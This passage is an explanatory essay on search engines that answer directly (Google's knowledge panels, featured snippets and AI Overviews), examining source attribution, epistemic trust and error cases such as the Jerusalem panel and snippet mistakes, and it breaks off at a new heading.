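# Search engines that answer without citing sources: trust, unannounced changes and whether provenance should be required

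## From lists of links to written answers

For most of the history of web search, search engines responded to a query with a ranked list of web pages. The user opened a few, compared them and came to a conclusion. Google, which has about 90% of the search market according to Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, now often puts a statement above the list, and newer companies such as Perplexity have built products that lead with one. A direct answer is a statement that a search engine gives above or in place of a list of pages.

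Direct answers save time when people want a simple fact, such as the height of a mountain. But critics charge that a search company that states answers, sometimes without a source, becomes an arbiter of truth, meaning that people treat its answer about a disputed fact as settling the matter. How far this criticism holds depends on who chose the sources, who wrote the answer and what readers could check, all of which vary considerably between types of search result.

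### One query in four forms

People ask Google questions such as whether acetaminophen (paracetamol, best known in the US as Tylenol) is safe in pregnancy. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 85% of pregnant women had used Google to find information about pregnancy. Over 80% said what they found online had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, and only 42% had checked it with a doctor.

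In September 2025 the Trump administration told pregnant women to avoid acetaminophen (Tylenol), citing a link to autism that Techdirt called unproven at the time (*Trump Admin Tells Expecting Mothers To Avoid Tylenol Due To Unproven Link*, 2025). Later research has gone against the warning. Cunningham (2026), in *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*, reported on another study that compared siblings with different exposure before birth. Dolan (2026), in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*, described a review in which the apparent risks shrank when the reviewers excluded weaker studies.

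When Google returns a list of links, its software selects and ranks pages that publishers have written. Cleveland Clinic's *Is It Safe To Take Tylenol if You're Pregnant?* answers "generally, yes" and attributes this to an obstetrician, Salena Zanotti. Harvard Health Publishing's *Is acetaminophen safe during pregnancy?* opens more cautiously, with a 2021 consensus statement from a group of doctors and scientists. A local newspaper report, The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*, covers guidance from the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, which recommends the drug as the "first-line" defence against pain and fever. A reader who sees these links can tell who is giving the advice and that it differs slightly between sources. Google still has power over what that reader sees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and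 Ethics* describes search engines as gatekeepers that decide, often without transparency, which results users see and in what order.

A knowledge panel is a box of facts that Google selects from its own database, the Knowledge Graph, and presents as it chooses. The format suits settled facts, such as acetaminophen's other names, but a judgement about taking the drug during pregnancy is hard to fit into a database field because it depends on the dose and on how one weighs the studies. If the box shows no source, readers have to search again to check the facts. Users cannot turn panels off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but a "Web" filter reduces the results to text links.

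For a featured snippet, Google copies a passage from one web page and places it above the other results. Google chooses the page and where the passage starts and stops, so the snippet can leave out a condition. For example, Cleveland Clinic says under its headline that the evidence of safety applies to acetaminophen "used correctly", but a snippet made from the line "The quick answer is, generally, yes" would omit that. The reader can still follow the link to find the condition, and other opinions remain lower on the results page.

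The newest form is the AI Overview, which Google launched in the US in May 2024. Google's systems pick several pages, and its large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more of it, writes a summary from them. No obstetrician or editor has signed the summary. The reader can check the links that Google attaches, but this takes more work than checking a snippet because one sentence may combine several pages. Hu and colleagues found that when an AI Overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same results page, the two were inconsistent in a third of cases.

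### How a search engine grounds an answer

Grounding means having a language model write from pages retrieved for the query instead of from its training alone. Engineers also call it retrieval-augmented generation. In its guide for website owners Google describes the main stages, which for the acetaminophen query would run roughly like this:

1. The model turns the one query into several related searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. Google's example is a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for herbicides, for removal without chemicals and for prevention. Here the searches might cover obstetricians' advice, studies of autism and safe doses.
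2. Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages for those searches from its index, the catalogue of web pages it has already collected.
3. The model takes in the retrieved text along with the question and writes a reply.
4. The system attaches links to supporting pages. Brave's *Source attribution*, a glossary entry from a rival search company, explains what this requires: the software must keep each page's address with its text all the way through, so that it can pair the address with the statements drawn from that page.

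Much of the selection happens in the first two steps, where someone who typed one question gets pages that matched several others. The third step can change the meaning. A model may drop a condition about dose, or join two findings into a claim that neither page makes, and the link will look the same either way. Claim support means that the cited page contains what the answer asserts. Google wrote in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that it designed AI Overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support, but it warns on its help page that they "can and will make mistakes".

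Google has since made checking somewhat easier. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes to how links appear. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reports that these include more links near the text they support and previews on desktop computers. Readers may still not open the links. In a Pew Research Center study that Communications of the ACM cites, only 1% of users who saw an AI Overview clicked a link inside it. Adding links solves the problem of answers without sources, but it does not ensure that the sources support the answer or that anyone opens them.

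A language model that answers without retrieving documents has no source to link to. It learns by adjusting many internal values until its predictions of the next word fit the text it trains on. Each document shifts many of those values slightly, and training leaves no record of which document changed which values. When such a model writes that acetaminophen is usually safe in pregnancy, the sentence reflects a pattern across leaflets, articles and forum posts, and no single page is its source. The model can produce a reference on request, but it generates the reference the same way as the rest of its text, so the cited work may not contain the claim. Grounding answers in retrieved documents reduces this problem but does not remove it, because training still affects how the model words what it retrieves.

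### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers call it testimony when a person believes something because someone else has stated it. Most of what a layperson believes about medicines rests on testimony, and *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) asks how such beliefs can be rational. Suppose a researcher has evidence for a claim and a patient has none. For Hardwig, the patient's belief is rational if the patient has good reason to think the researcher has done the inquiry the claim needs, even if the patient could not understand the evidence. The patient can also rely on someone who vouches for the researcher, as a family doctor vouches for a cardiologist by recommending one. But the chain must end with someone who has the evidence, and Hardwig grants that when people cannot find out who the experts are, "rational deference becomes impossible".

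Hardwig also considers when a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert. A layperson's objections to the expert's reasoning carry little weight, because only another expert can judge them. But the layperson can still object that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such objections matter less among experts, who can test the argument itself. If an answer omits its source, the layperson therefore loses the main grounds for doubting it.

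Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig made this trust sound blinder than it needs to be, and asked what a novice can rely on when two experts disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of the experts' interests or biases, and track records.

Agreement is trickier than it looks. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy* opens with the same words as the pages of that title from ColumbiaDoctors and Children's Hospital at Montefiore. Kaiser Permanente publishes nearly the same text, with touches such as "doctor or midwife" for "doctor". Four medical institutions look like four opinions. Goldman's test of whether a second source adds anything compares two probabilities. Let H be the claim, X the first source's endorsement of it and Y the second's. Once the reader knows X,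 learning Y multiplies the odds on H by

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)

The likelihood ratio for a second source is the chance that it agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the chance that it agrees if the claim is false. A site that reprints whatever its supplier sends will agree in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing new. Suppose a hospital page is three times as likely to call a drug safe when the drug is safe as when it isn't. A reader who starts out undecided should be 75% confident that the drug is safe after reading one such page. A second page that reached its view independently should raise that to 90%, but three reprints of the first page should leave it at 75%.

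If doctors at each hospital reviewed the text and would have rejected a false claim, the copies do add some evidence, since Goldman requires only partial independence. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions more broadly whether novices reliably reach a better justified view by judging the experts. Still, a reader who can open the four pages can notice that they repeat the same text, which is impossible for someone who reads only "doctors say it's usually safe", with no link.

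Judging a source's interests and track record depends even more on knowing who the source is. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows the sponsor can discount the conclusions accordingly. Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge today may later become easy for anyone to check. Ordinary people cannot now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Laypeople can therefore keep a rough record of who turns out to be right, provided they know who made each prediction.

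When an answer doesn't name its source, readers also don't see the sources that disagree with it. A reader who can compare the tone of Cleveland Clinic with that of Harvard Health Publishing learns that doctors have argued about the drug, but a single-sentence answer can hide that. When Google introduced AI Mode, its conversational search, in March 2025, it conceded that responses may reflect the imbalance when most of the web takes one view. It added that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different answers. However, Hu and colleagues found no evidence that AI Overviews on pregnancy and baby care followed the slant of the question.

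Google's defenders could reply that readers can judge Google instead. The search engine would then be Hardwig's C, who need not know medicine so long as C knows whom to trust. That fits the old list of links well. In a 2012 article in the journal *Metaphilosophy*, Simpson called search engines surrogate experts and proposed assessing them by how quickly a searcher reaches a relevant link, whether credible sources come first, and whether the ranking is a defensible judgement of relevance. *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012), an Institute of Network Cultures blog post about the article, stresses that a search engine can testify only that someone is a good informant. Its author already noted the Knowledge Graph as a counterexample, and AI Overviews are a much larger one. A search engine that picks sources well may still restate them badly, and readers have little chance to learn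 how reliably it restates them when each answer may draw on different pages. Google reports that people who use AI Overviews are more satisfied with their results, but satisfaction is a poor substitute for a record of accurate restatement. *Answering machines* argues that search engines should meet epistemic standards whether or not they please their users.

### Measuring concentration

Epistemic authority is the standing to be believed without having one's reasons checked. Whether direct answers concentrate it depends on three factors that can vary independently.

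Control over selection is the extent to which one provider decides which sources underlie what a reader sees. It is already considerable in a ranked list and grows when Google features one page above the rest or merges several into a summary. Users have a little influence through the Web filter and Preferred Sources. According to Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, Preferred Sources now makes links from a user's chosen sites easier to spot in AI answers.

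Publishers mostly control the wording of ranked pages and featured snippets because they write the sentences, though Google chooses which part to show. Google controls the wording of knowledge panels and AI Overviews because it composes the text itself.

Reach is the number of people who get the answer from one provider. Google's AI Overviews had over two billion monthly users by mid-2025, according to figures from its parent company reported in Communications of the ACM. Google's reach also extends to fact-checking. De Villiers-Botha points out in *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation* that people who follow the usual advice to fact-check social media will very likely do so through Google.

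A small company might choose every source and write every word for only a few thousand users, while Google's ranked list brings other people's words to a vast public. A provider that has a large audience and controls both the sources and the wording is the strongest candidate for concentrated authority, though it would have that authority only if people believed its answers without checking.

One question is whether direct answers concentrate epistemic authority in this sense. Another is how users could detect a silent change, which is an unannounced change to an answer or to the system that writes it. A third is whether search engines should have to show provenance, the record of where a claim came from and how it reached the answer. Attribution, usually a name and a link, is the part of that record that readers see. The Institute of Network Cultures recounts that Simpson regarded objective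 search results as a public good and saw this as a prima facie case for regulation. At the time, the worry was still the order of the links.

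## Google's knowledge panels: facts shown without their sources

Knowledge panels are the clearest example of a search engine answering without a source. Google launched them in 2012 along with the Knowledge Graph, the database behind them. By 2020 Google had collected over 500 billion facts about five billion people, places and things. Panels and similar answer boxes appeared on roughly a third of Google's 100 billion monthly searches in 2016, according to a Washington Post report that NDTV republished. Google's choices about which facts to show and how to word them therefore reached a very large audience.

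### How a fact loses its source

Databases of this kind store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Provenance, power and place* (Ford and Graham, 2016) gives the example of Johannesburg (subject), "city in" (relation) and South Africa (object). Each item has its own identifier, so engineers can add a new fact about Johannesburg without changing the old ones. When someone searches for the largest city in South Africa, software can look for a triple that contains "largest city in" and "South Africa" and return its subject.

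A triple has no place for a source, but a database can store one next to it. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) used the Knowledge Vault, a Google research collection of facts that programs had extracted from web pages. For each triple, the researchers recorded which page it came from and which program had extracted it. A panel can fill a line such as "Population" from the triple alone, so readers see the source only if someone designs the panel to retrieve and display it.

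The people who first proposed this kind of web expected software to pass along the source of a fact. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and two colleagues imagined an online service that unexpectedly places someone in Johannesburg. The user's computer requests proof, and the service supplies it. Ford and Graham point out that Google's panels adopted the short, machine-readable statements but omitted the proof.

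Some facts already lack a source when they reach Google. Google takes some facts from Wikidata, a database that volunteers run as a sister project to Wikipedia. Ford and Graham reported that half of Wikidata's statements had no source and that about another 30% were credited to Wikipedia with no article named. Bots had copied most of the entries.

Licences also made it easy to leave out the source. Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who reuses its text to credit it, but Wikidata waives all such rights. Companies that reuse Wikidata don't have to tell readers where the data came from, according to The Signpost (2015), a newsletter about Wikipedia. It added that Google had paid for a quarter of Wikidata's initial development. Google also owned Freebase, an older, user-built database that partly powered the Knowledge Graph. *Migrating Freebase to Wikidata* (Vrandečić, Pellissier-Tanon and colleagues)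 notes that Freebase's licence did ask for credit. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues) reports that Google decided in 2014 to offer Freebase's contents to Wikidata.

The licences only partly explain the missing sources. Copyright generally doesn't cover individual facts, so Google could probably have reused most of them without credit anyway. It could also have shown its sources voluntarily, since no licence prohibited that.

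### Jerusalem in three words

A missing source matters most when people disagree about the fact. In Slate's *Why Does Google Say Jerusalem Is the Capital of Israel?* (2015), the geographer Mark Graham described a panel that labelled Jerusalem "Capital of Israel". Google showed the label to people searching from Britain, the United States, Israel and the Palestinian Territories. Israelis and Palestinians both claim the city as their capital, and at the time it hosted no foreign embassies. (The United States recognised Israel's claim in December 2017.)

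Heather Ford, who studied the case with Graham, notes in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Semantic Cities* that the panel did credit the city's area and population to UNData, a United Nations database. It gave no source for the line about the capital, so readers could not check the most contested of these facts.

Ford and Graham traced the label back through Google's data sources. Graham (2016) explains in *Semantic Cities* that they compared the Arabic, Hebrew and English versions of Wikipedia with Wikidata, Freebase and Google. English Wikipedia had almost 1,500 words on the city's contested status, by the Washington Post's count, and Google reduced this to three words.

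Graham argues that several views of the city can be legitimate and that these are hard to combine in a single database entry. This is a better argument against the panel than against databases, because a database could hold one triple for each claim and record who recognises it. The Post reported that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, was working on a database that would accommodate conflicting sources. The panel had room for only one line under the city's name, so somebody had to decide what to put there or write software to decide.

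Copying facts between databases can also change their meaning. *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure* gives the example of Tibet. English Wikipedia separates the geographic region from the Tibet Autonomous Region, which is a political unit, while Wikipedias in other languages make this distinction differently. A bot that matches these articles to one central entry has to treat them as being about the same thing.

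Graham thought it possible that a manager or engineer had chosen the label to make a political point, but far more likely that software had produced it from the underlying data. Another result from the same year supports the second explanation. Jewish Business News (2015), citing the Israeli site Ynet, reported that staff in the city of Ra'anana had looked up Israel's president, Reuven Rivlin, while preparing a speech. Google gave his birthplace as "Jerusalem, the State of Palestine". A company with a deliberate policy on Jerusalem would be unlikely to publish both this and the label Graham discussed.

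Google's labels for other places also followed no consistent rule. Graham found that Google called Northern Cyprus a state, though only one other country recognised it, and called Kosovo a territory, though 112 countries recognised it as a state. Google may have had no view on either, but millions of readers saw one answer and couldn't tell whether it reflected a considered judgement or an accident of the data.

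### Disputing a panel

Ford and Graham tried to check the population of Oxford. In August 2016 the panel gave a figure with no source. Clicking on it showed the same figure in larger type, followed by a link to the Wikipedia article on Oxford, which had a different, more recent figure. They guessed that Google had copied an older version of the article, but had no way to confirm it.

Users could report an error through a "Feedback" link, but they got no reply. Ford and Graham argue that users couldn't tell Google whether its facts were accurate, which seems too strong because their own screenshots show a link marked "Wrong?" and a form for describing the problem. Their better complaint is that the process was private. Other readers couldn't see that somebody had challenged a figure, and the person who challenged it never learned what Google had decided or why.

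Readers could instead try to correct the fact at its source, but they first had to work out what that source was, because the panel didn't tell them. On Wikipedia, they could follow a citation or argue with other editors in public. Wikidata required more technical skill, and its editors had to hold their discussions in English. Ford and Graham borrow from the economist Amartya Sen, who judged development programmes by what they leave people able to do. By that measure, someone who reads an unsourced panel loses the ability to question a statement, as well as the information about where it came from.

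The Post's report described an error that went unnoticed for years. Google had listed Hillary Clinton's height as 5 feet 7 inches, apparently because of an unsourced 2007 edit to Wikipedia, which Wikipedia's editors later debated and deleted. By May 2016 Google had replaced the panel with a featured snippet that gave her height as "5 feet tall, maybe 5'2"". The Post called this wrong as well, but readers could at least click through and see that it came from a site called CelebHeights.com. Google didn't notify people who had read the first answer that it had been withdrawn, and the Post could trace the error only because Wikipedia keeps its old edits.

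Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, told the Post that such panels undermine "people's ability to verify information". He also called the missing citations a ploy to make Google look more authoritative, though the Post's report offers no evidence of such a motive. Google replied that its goal was to be useful and that it would never be perfect. It had already made some panels easier to trust by having doctors at Google and the Mayo Clinic check the medical ones and by linking panels about food to a US government nutrition database.

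Google defended the panels more fully in 2020, saying that they help people understand a subject quickly and draw on hundreds of sources, including licensed data for music and sport. *Investigating the Effects of Google's Search Engine Result Page* offers some independent support for their usefulness. Its participants searched for unfamiliar news sites and found the panels valuable for judging whether a site was credible.

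Google offers two main ways to get errors corrected. Anyone can send feedback, which Google analyses to find out how the mistake got through. It removes inaccurate facts that break its policies, and gives priority to civic, medical, scientific and historical topics and to cases that risk serious harm. The subject of a panel can also "claim" it by proving who they are, and then suggest changes directly. Claiming works reasonably well for a singer whose birthday is wrong, but it helps less with Jerusalem, since no one representative could speak for everyone who disputes the label. Neither route requires Google to publish what it changed, and Google's explanation does not commit it to showing a source for each fact.

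Showing a source doesn't prevent errors either. Kelly (2019) reported in *Google's Knowledge Panels Are Magnifying Disinformation* that in August 2019 a panel described the white nationalist "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville as "an equal rights movement". The panel cited Wikipedia, so suspicious readers could check the source, but everyone else still saw a false description at the top of the page.

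### Hiding Wikipedia from Google's users

In *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017) tested how much people notice about where a panel's facts come from. They built a Chrome extension that removed Wikipedia's material from Google's results, and they didn't tell participants about the removal.

Their first study followed 22 people from a university community for two to three weeks on their own computers. At the start of each search session, the extension randomly chose one of three treatments:

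- It left the results alone, apart from a delay of 300 milliseconds to match the slowdown in the other two treatments.
- It removed panels and answer boxes whose contents came, or might have come, from Wikipedia.
- It removed those boxes and all ordinary links to Wikipedia as well.

The participants made 4,092 queries. When Google's results included Wikipedia links, people clicked on something 26.1% of the time if the extension left the links visible and 14.0% of the time if it hid them. This drop was only marginally significant once the researchers allowed for differences between participants (p = 0.065), but it suggests that Google depended heavily on Wikipedia, which volunteers write.

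The second study examined panels more directly. The researchers recruited 224 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them seven things to look up. Half the design compared participants who saw Google's normal results with participants who saw results without the Wikipedia-based boxes but with the Wikipedia links still in place. On the main set of tasks, people with the boxes visited Wikipedia after 11.1% of searches, compared with 20.5% for people without them. This difference remained after allowing for individual participants.

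McMahon and colleagues then asked where people had found their information, and coded 689 replies:

| Where people said they found the information | Boxes shown | Boxes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 52% | 9% |
| Wikipedia | 22% | 34% |

Somebody who reads a fact on Google's page and says "Google" is correctly reporting where they read it, and the researchers didn't measure whether people believed the fact more as a result. In the first study, only 7% of the boxes that answered a question directly had no citation, but the individual facts in knowledge panels almost never had one. Some boxes credited Wikipedia in small type. Because the extension removed whole boxes, the experiment can't separate the effect of a missing source from that of a source people overlooked. The experiment does show that Google often got the credit for other people's work, which is one way a search company can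 acquire epistemic authority.

The loss of visits could eventually affect the accuracy of the panels. Wikipedia needs readers because some of them become editors or donors, and 84.5% of the 298 Wikipedia visits in the first study came through Google. If panels answer those readers' questions, fewer people may visit and correct the articles that Google copies. The two studies were too short to test this, and they covered only desktop computers.

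The source is easier to miss on phones and voice assistants. On a phone, Google often breaks a panel into several boxes and scatters them among the results. A spoken answer can't include a link, so the assistant must either name its source aloud or send it to a screen. McMahon and colleagues noted that Apple's Siri and Amazon's Echo were already using Wikipedia's content in this way. If such a device answers "Jerusalem" and stops, the listener has no source to check and no list of other results.

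### Scoring websites by their facts

Since readers rarely check facts, a search engine might try to do it for them. Dong and colleagues, all at Google, proposed a method called Knowledge-Based Trust, which would score a website by the probability that a fact it states is correct. Google's best-known measure of a page, PageRank, depends instead on which other pages link to it, so a popular gossip site can score highly.

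Nobody has a list of all the right values, so the method estimates the facts and the websites together. A fact is probably true if accurate sites state it, and a site is probably accurate if its facts are true. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight web pages and Barack Obama's nationality.

1. **Extract the claims.** Five programs read the pages and produce triples such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). They make many mistakes. In the example they report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, which looks like a tie.
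2. **Work out what each page really says.** The method gives more weight to reliable programs, and counts it as evidence against a claim when a good program fails to find it. For "USA" on the first page, four programs contribute 4.6 + 3.9 + 2.8 + 0.4 = 11.7, which converts to a probability of almost 1. On the sixth page only a poor program finds "USA", and the total is 0.4 − 4.6 − 0.7 − 4.5 = −9.4, or a probability of almost 0. After this step, four pages say USA, two say Kenya and two say nothing.
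3. **Weigh the competing values.** Let A be a page's accuracy and n the number of possible wrong answers. Each page that states a value multiplies the weight of that value by

nA / (1 − A)

Suppose every page starts with an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten wrong answers. The multiplier is then 10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15. USA scores 15⁴ = 50,625, Kenya scores 15² = 225, and the nine answers that no page gave score 1 each. Dividing by the total of 50,859 gives a probability of about 0.995 for USA and about 0.004 for Kenya.

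4. **Update the websites' scores.** A page's new accuracy is the average probability of its facts. Imagine that each page also states one other fact, which the method considers 99% likely. A page that said USA now scores about 0.99, and one that said Kenya scores about 0.5.
5. **Repeat until the numbers settle.** In the next round, a page that said USA has a multiplier of over 1,300, while a page that said Kenya has one of about 10.

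The method reaches the right answer here, but if four pages had listed Kenya and two had listed the USA, it would have given Kenya the same probability, 0.995. The calculation assumes that pages are right more often than chance. With ten possible wrong answers, a page's statement counts in favour of a value only if the page's accuracy is above 1 in 11.

It also assumes that pages make their statements independently. The four medical institutions with nearly identical advice on acetaminophen would count as four votes, although Goldman's test suggests that copies should add little or nothing. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that detecting copies across billions of sources remained unsolved.

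The method also assumes that every question has a single true answer. The researchers admit that this is wrong for some relations, since a person can have several children, but earlier tests had found that the assumption worked well in practice. It would work badly for Jerusalem, because the method would treat a political disagreement as a factual error. If four sites named the city as the capital of Israel and two as the capital of Palestine, the method would give the second claim a probability of 0.004 and lower the scores of the sites that made it.

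To test the method, the researchers treated facts in Freebase as settled. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had only a different value for the same subject and relation. They left out triples for which Freebase had no value. They also marked impossible claims as false, such as a claim that an athlete weighs over 1,000 pounds.

The method can judge websites without Freebase, a database built by volunteers, but it did better when the researchers used Freebase to set the starting scores. A standard measure of how well it ranked true triples above false ones rose from 0.439 to 0.693, where 1 is perfect. However, the test counted a triple as true only if Freebase contained it, so part of the improvement may have been agreement with Freebase.

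A check by hand is more convincing. The researchers scored 5.6 million websites for accuracy and sampled 100 of those that scored above 0.9. They judged 85 trustworthy, on criteria that included whether at least nine of ten sampled facts were correct and whether the facts were more than trivial. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, so the method had found good sites that a ranking based on links alone would have missed. It also put all 15 gossip sites they examined in the bottom half, although 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank.

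A search engine that ranked pages this way would come closer to judging what is true than one that counts links, because it would demote sites that contradicted its conclusions. Dong and colleagues suggested adding the score to existing signals and did not report that Google used it in live search. Two years later, McMahon and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether Google had put even the Knowledge Vault into production.

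## Featured snippets: one page chosen as the answer

Google introduced featured snippets in January 2014. They link to the page they quote, whereas knowledge panels often name no source. Critics still accused Google of acting as an arbiter of truth, because it had picked one page out of many and presented it as the answer.

Google's leaders had wanted to give single answers for years. Foremski's *Google CEO vows one right answer for every search and universal reach* paraphrases Eric Schmidt, chief executive from 2001 to 2011, as telling the interviewer Charlie Rose that everyone who searched should get only one answer, and that answer should always be right. By 2011 Schmidt was talking about a shift from "link-based" to "algorithmically based" answers. Nieman Lab (2011) warned that this could hurt publishers who relied on Google to send them people with questions.

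### How Google picks a passage

Google takes a snippet from a page that already ranks highly if its systems determine that a short passage would answer the question. Google's help page says only that the choice depends on how well a page answers the question and how helpful it is. *Direct Answers in Google Search Results*, a study of real queries, advises website owners to use wording close to the queries people type, write a comprehensive introduction, and use lists and tables. These practices make a passage easier to find and copy, but not more likely to be true.

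The systems also show an answer only when their confidence in it is high enough. In 2018, Google gave the example of people who asked how the Romans told time at night and had been getting a snippet about sundials, which don't work in the dark. Many pages mentioned sundials, so the systems had high confidence in an answer about how Romans told time in general. Fewer pages discussed the night, so the systems used the general answer. The page they copied did explain that Romans used water clocks at night, but people who read only the snippet missed this.

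### The "One True Answer" errors

Danny Sullivan, the journalist who founded the trade site Search Engine Land, called the feature Google's "One True Answer". His March 2017 article there, *Google's "One True Answer" problem*, collected mistakes going back to 2014. He thought few came from deliberate manipulation, and that for any error favouring one political side he could find another favouring the opposite side.

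One snippet listed several US presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan, without conclusive evidence for any of them. Pixel Envy's *Bad Answers From Google's Featured Snippets* quotes an account of how it came up in Peter Shulman's history class at Case Western Reserve University. A student asked whether President Warren Harding had been in the Klan. Shulman thought it unlikely, since Harding had favoured anti-lynching laws, but a second student took out a phone and announced that Google said yes.

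Search Engine Land's *Four US presidents in the KKK?* found that the site in the snippet had taken its text from another site, which seemed to be using an article posted in various places. Readers could therefore see which page Google had copied (attribution) but not who first made the claim (provenance). Searching for "presidents in the ku klux klan" instead of "presidents in the kkk" also produced a slightly different list from a different page.

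Another snippet said that Barack Obama was planning a coup. It came from Secrets of the Fed, a site popular with conspiracy theorists, while an ABC News story debunking the rumour appeared further down the page. Google later explained that it hadn't given enough weight to how authoritative pages were when queries were "rare and fringe". The query wasn't especially rare, since Sullivan had found it among Google's top suggestions for people who typed "Is Obama". The problem was more likely that people who believe in an imaginary coup write the most about it, so their pages match the question best.

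Some errors suggest that the software matched words without accounting for the page's meaning. In 2014 Google said that Obama was king of the United States. Search Engine Land reported the mistake, and Google then began using that report as its source for the same claim and was still doing so in 2017.

The Outline's *Wrong Answer* describes a similar case from 2015. Google answered the question "What happened to the dinosaurs?" with a passage that said people use dinosaurs to indoctrinate children about the age of the earth. The passage came from a fundamentalist Christian page with almost the same title as the question. Google made no comment, but a different passage later appeared in the box.

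Choosing only reputable sites wouldn't have prevented every error. When Sullivan asked whether Donald Trump was paranoid, Google quoted a political opinion piece from Slate, including the claim that he was mentally ill. Sullivan expected Slate to pass any test of authority Google might set.

Sullivan put Google's traffic at over five billion queries a day, with snippets on about 15% of them, or 750 million. Google later cited an outside test by Stone Temple that found snippets and related formats 97.4% accurate. If that rate held for ordinary searches, about 20 million snippets a day would have been wrong. This is only a rough estimate, because the test questions may not have resembled what people usually ask, but human reviewers clearly couldn't check every snippet.

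In 2017, Google defended snippets by saying that they were matched to queries automatically and that their content came from other sites. *Google's Fake News Problem Could Be Worse Than on Facebook* (Ingram, 2017) argued that Google implicitly endorses a story by featuring it, whereas Facebook users choose what to share. The Benton Institute's *Google Has Picked an Answer for You*, a summary of a news article, accused Google of "presenting itself as the authority on truth".

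Publishers wrote the text in the box, but Google alone decided whose text appeared there. Shulman's student treated the answer as settled even though it came with a link. Google Home, a voice assistant, began such answers with "According to" and the name of the site, and listeners heard no competing results. Sullivan suggested adding "Here's our best guess", which would at least have told listeners how Google had arrived at the answer.

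### Opposite answers to one question

Sullivan later joined Google, and in 2018 he wrote its account of how snippets worked and why they had failed. He acknowledged that "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" produced contradictory snippets. People who type either query want to know how reptiles rate as pets, but the closest match for each wording is a page that answers yes.

Each searcher sees an accurate quotation from a real page and has no reason to suspect that changing one word of the question would reverse the answer. Two people who disagree about reptiles could both cite Google in support, so Google doesn't settle the disagreement but returns the view implied by each person's question.

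Users can detect this by searching for the opposite claim, but Sullivan observed in 2017 that people generally don't. The same habit weakens Google's system for reporting errors. Someone who asks whether Obama is planning a coup may be pleased to read that he is and not report the answer, and the people most likely to object probably never run the search.

### Google's fixes

In April 2017 Google added an option to report a snippet as "misleading or inaccurate", according to Poynter (2017). It also gave its paid search-result raters more detailed examples of hoaxes, conspiracy theories and other low-quality pages. Their ratings helped Google's systems recognise queries that tend to attract such pages, and Google could then withhold the snippet.

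Google also began to show more than one snippet for some queries. *New Google Multifaceted Featured Snippets Focuses On Multi-Intent Queries* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2018) gives the example of "garden needs full sun?", which could be asking which garden plants need full sun or what counts as full sun. The format addresses ambiguous questions, but a question about reptiles as pets is clear and its answers are disputed. Google said only that the format might eventually help with such contradictions.

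In 2022 Google announced a check on callouts, the words or phrases it sometimes displays in large type above a snippet. For a question about how long sunlight takes to reach the earth, the callout is "8 and ⅓ minutes". A language model called MUM (Multitask Unified Model) compares the callout with other high-quality sources to see whether they generally agree, even if they use different words. Google said the check had meaningfully improved callouts but published no figures.

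The announcement also described questions with false premises, which a consensus check can't catch. In reply to "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", Google had shown the correct date of Lincoln's assassination, which other sources would have confirmed. Google trained its systems to recognise such questions and said that this had reduced the snippets shown for them by 40%.

### Whose consensus?

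The check should work well for the sunlight figure, because many reliable sources give it and nobody seriously disputes it. It would probably have removed some of the 2017 errors if it had covered whole passages and not only callouts. The list of presidents said to have been in the Klan had been copied from site to site, so counting the pages that agreed would have made it look reliable. Restricting the comparison to high-quality sources makes this mistake less likely, though it wouldn't exclude the hospitals that publish the same text about acetaminophen.

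Google decides which sources count as high quality and how much agreement is enough. Its announcement didn't offer to show readers which pages had agreed. Readers may get a more accurate answer, but the snippet links to one page, and they never see the others that gave Google part of its reason for trusting the callout.

Google's policy for snippets goes further, in that they shouldn't contradict well-established or expert consensus on civic, historical, medical and scientific topics of public interest. In medicine, this rule is close to Hardwig's advice to laypeople. It is harder to apply to the status of Jerusalem, where people disagree about what the consensus is. The rule leaves dissenting pages in the ordinary results, which limits Google's power somewhat.

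A test of consensus therefore partly answers the complaint that Google promotes falsehoods. The complaint about authority mostly shifts to how Google judges which group of sources to believe, and readers have less chance to examine that judgement than they had to examine a single page.

### Whether a perfect system should give one answer

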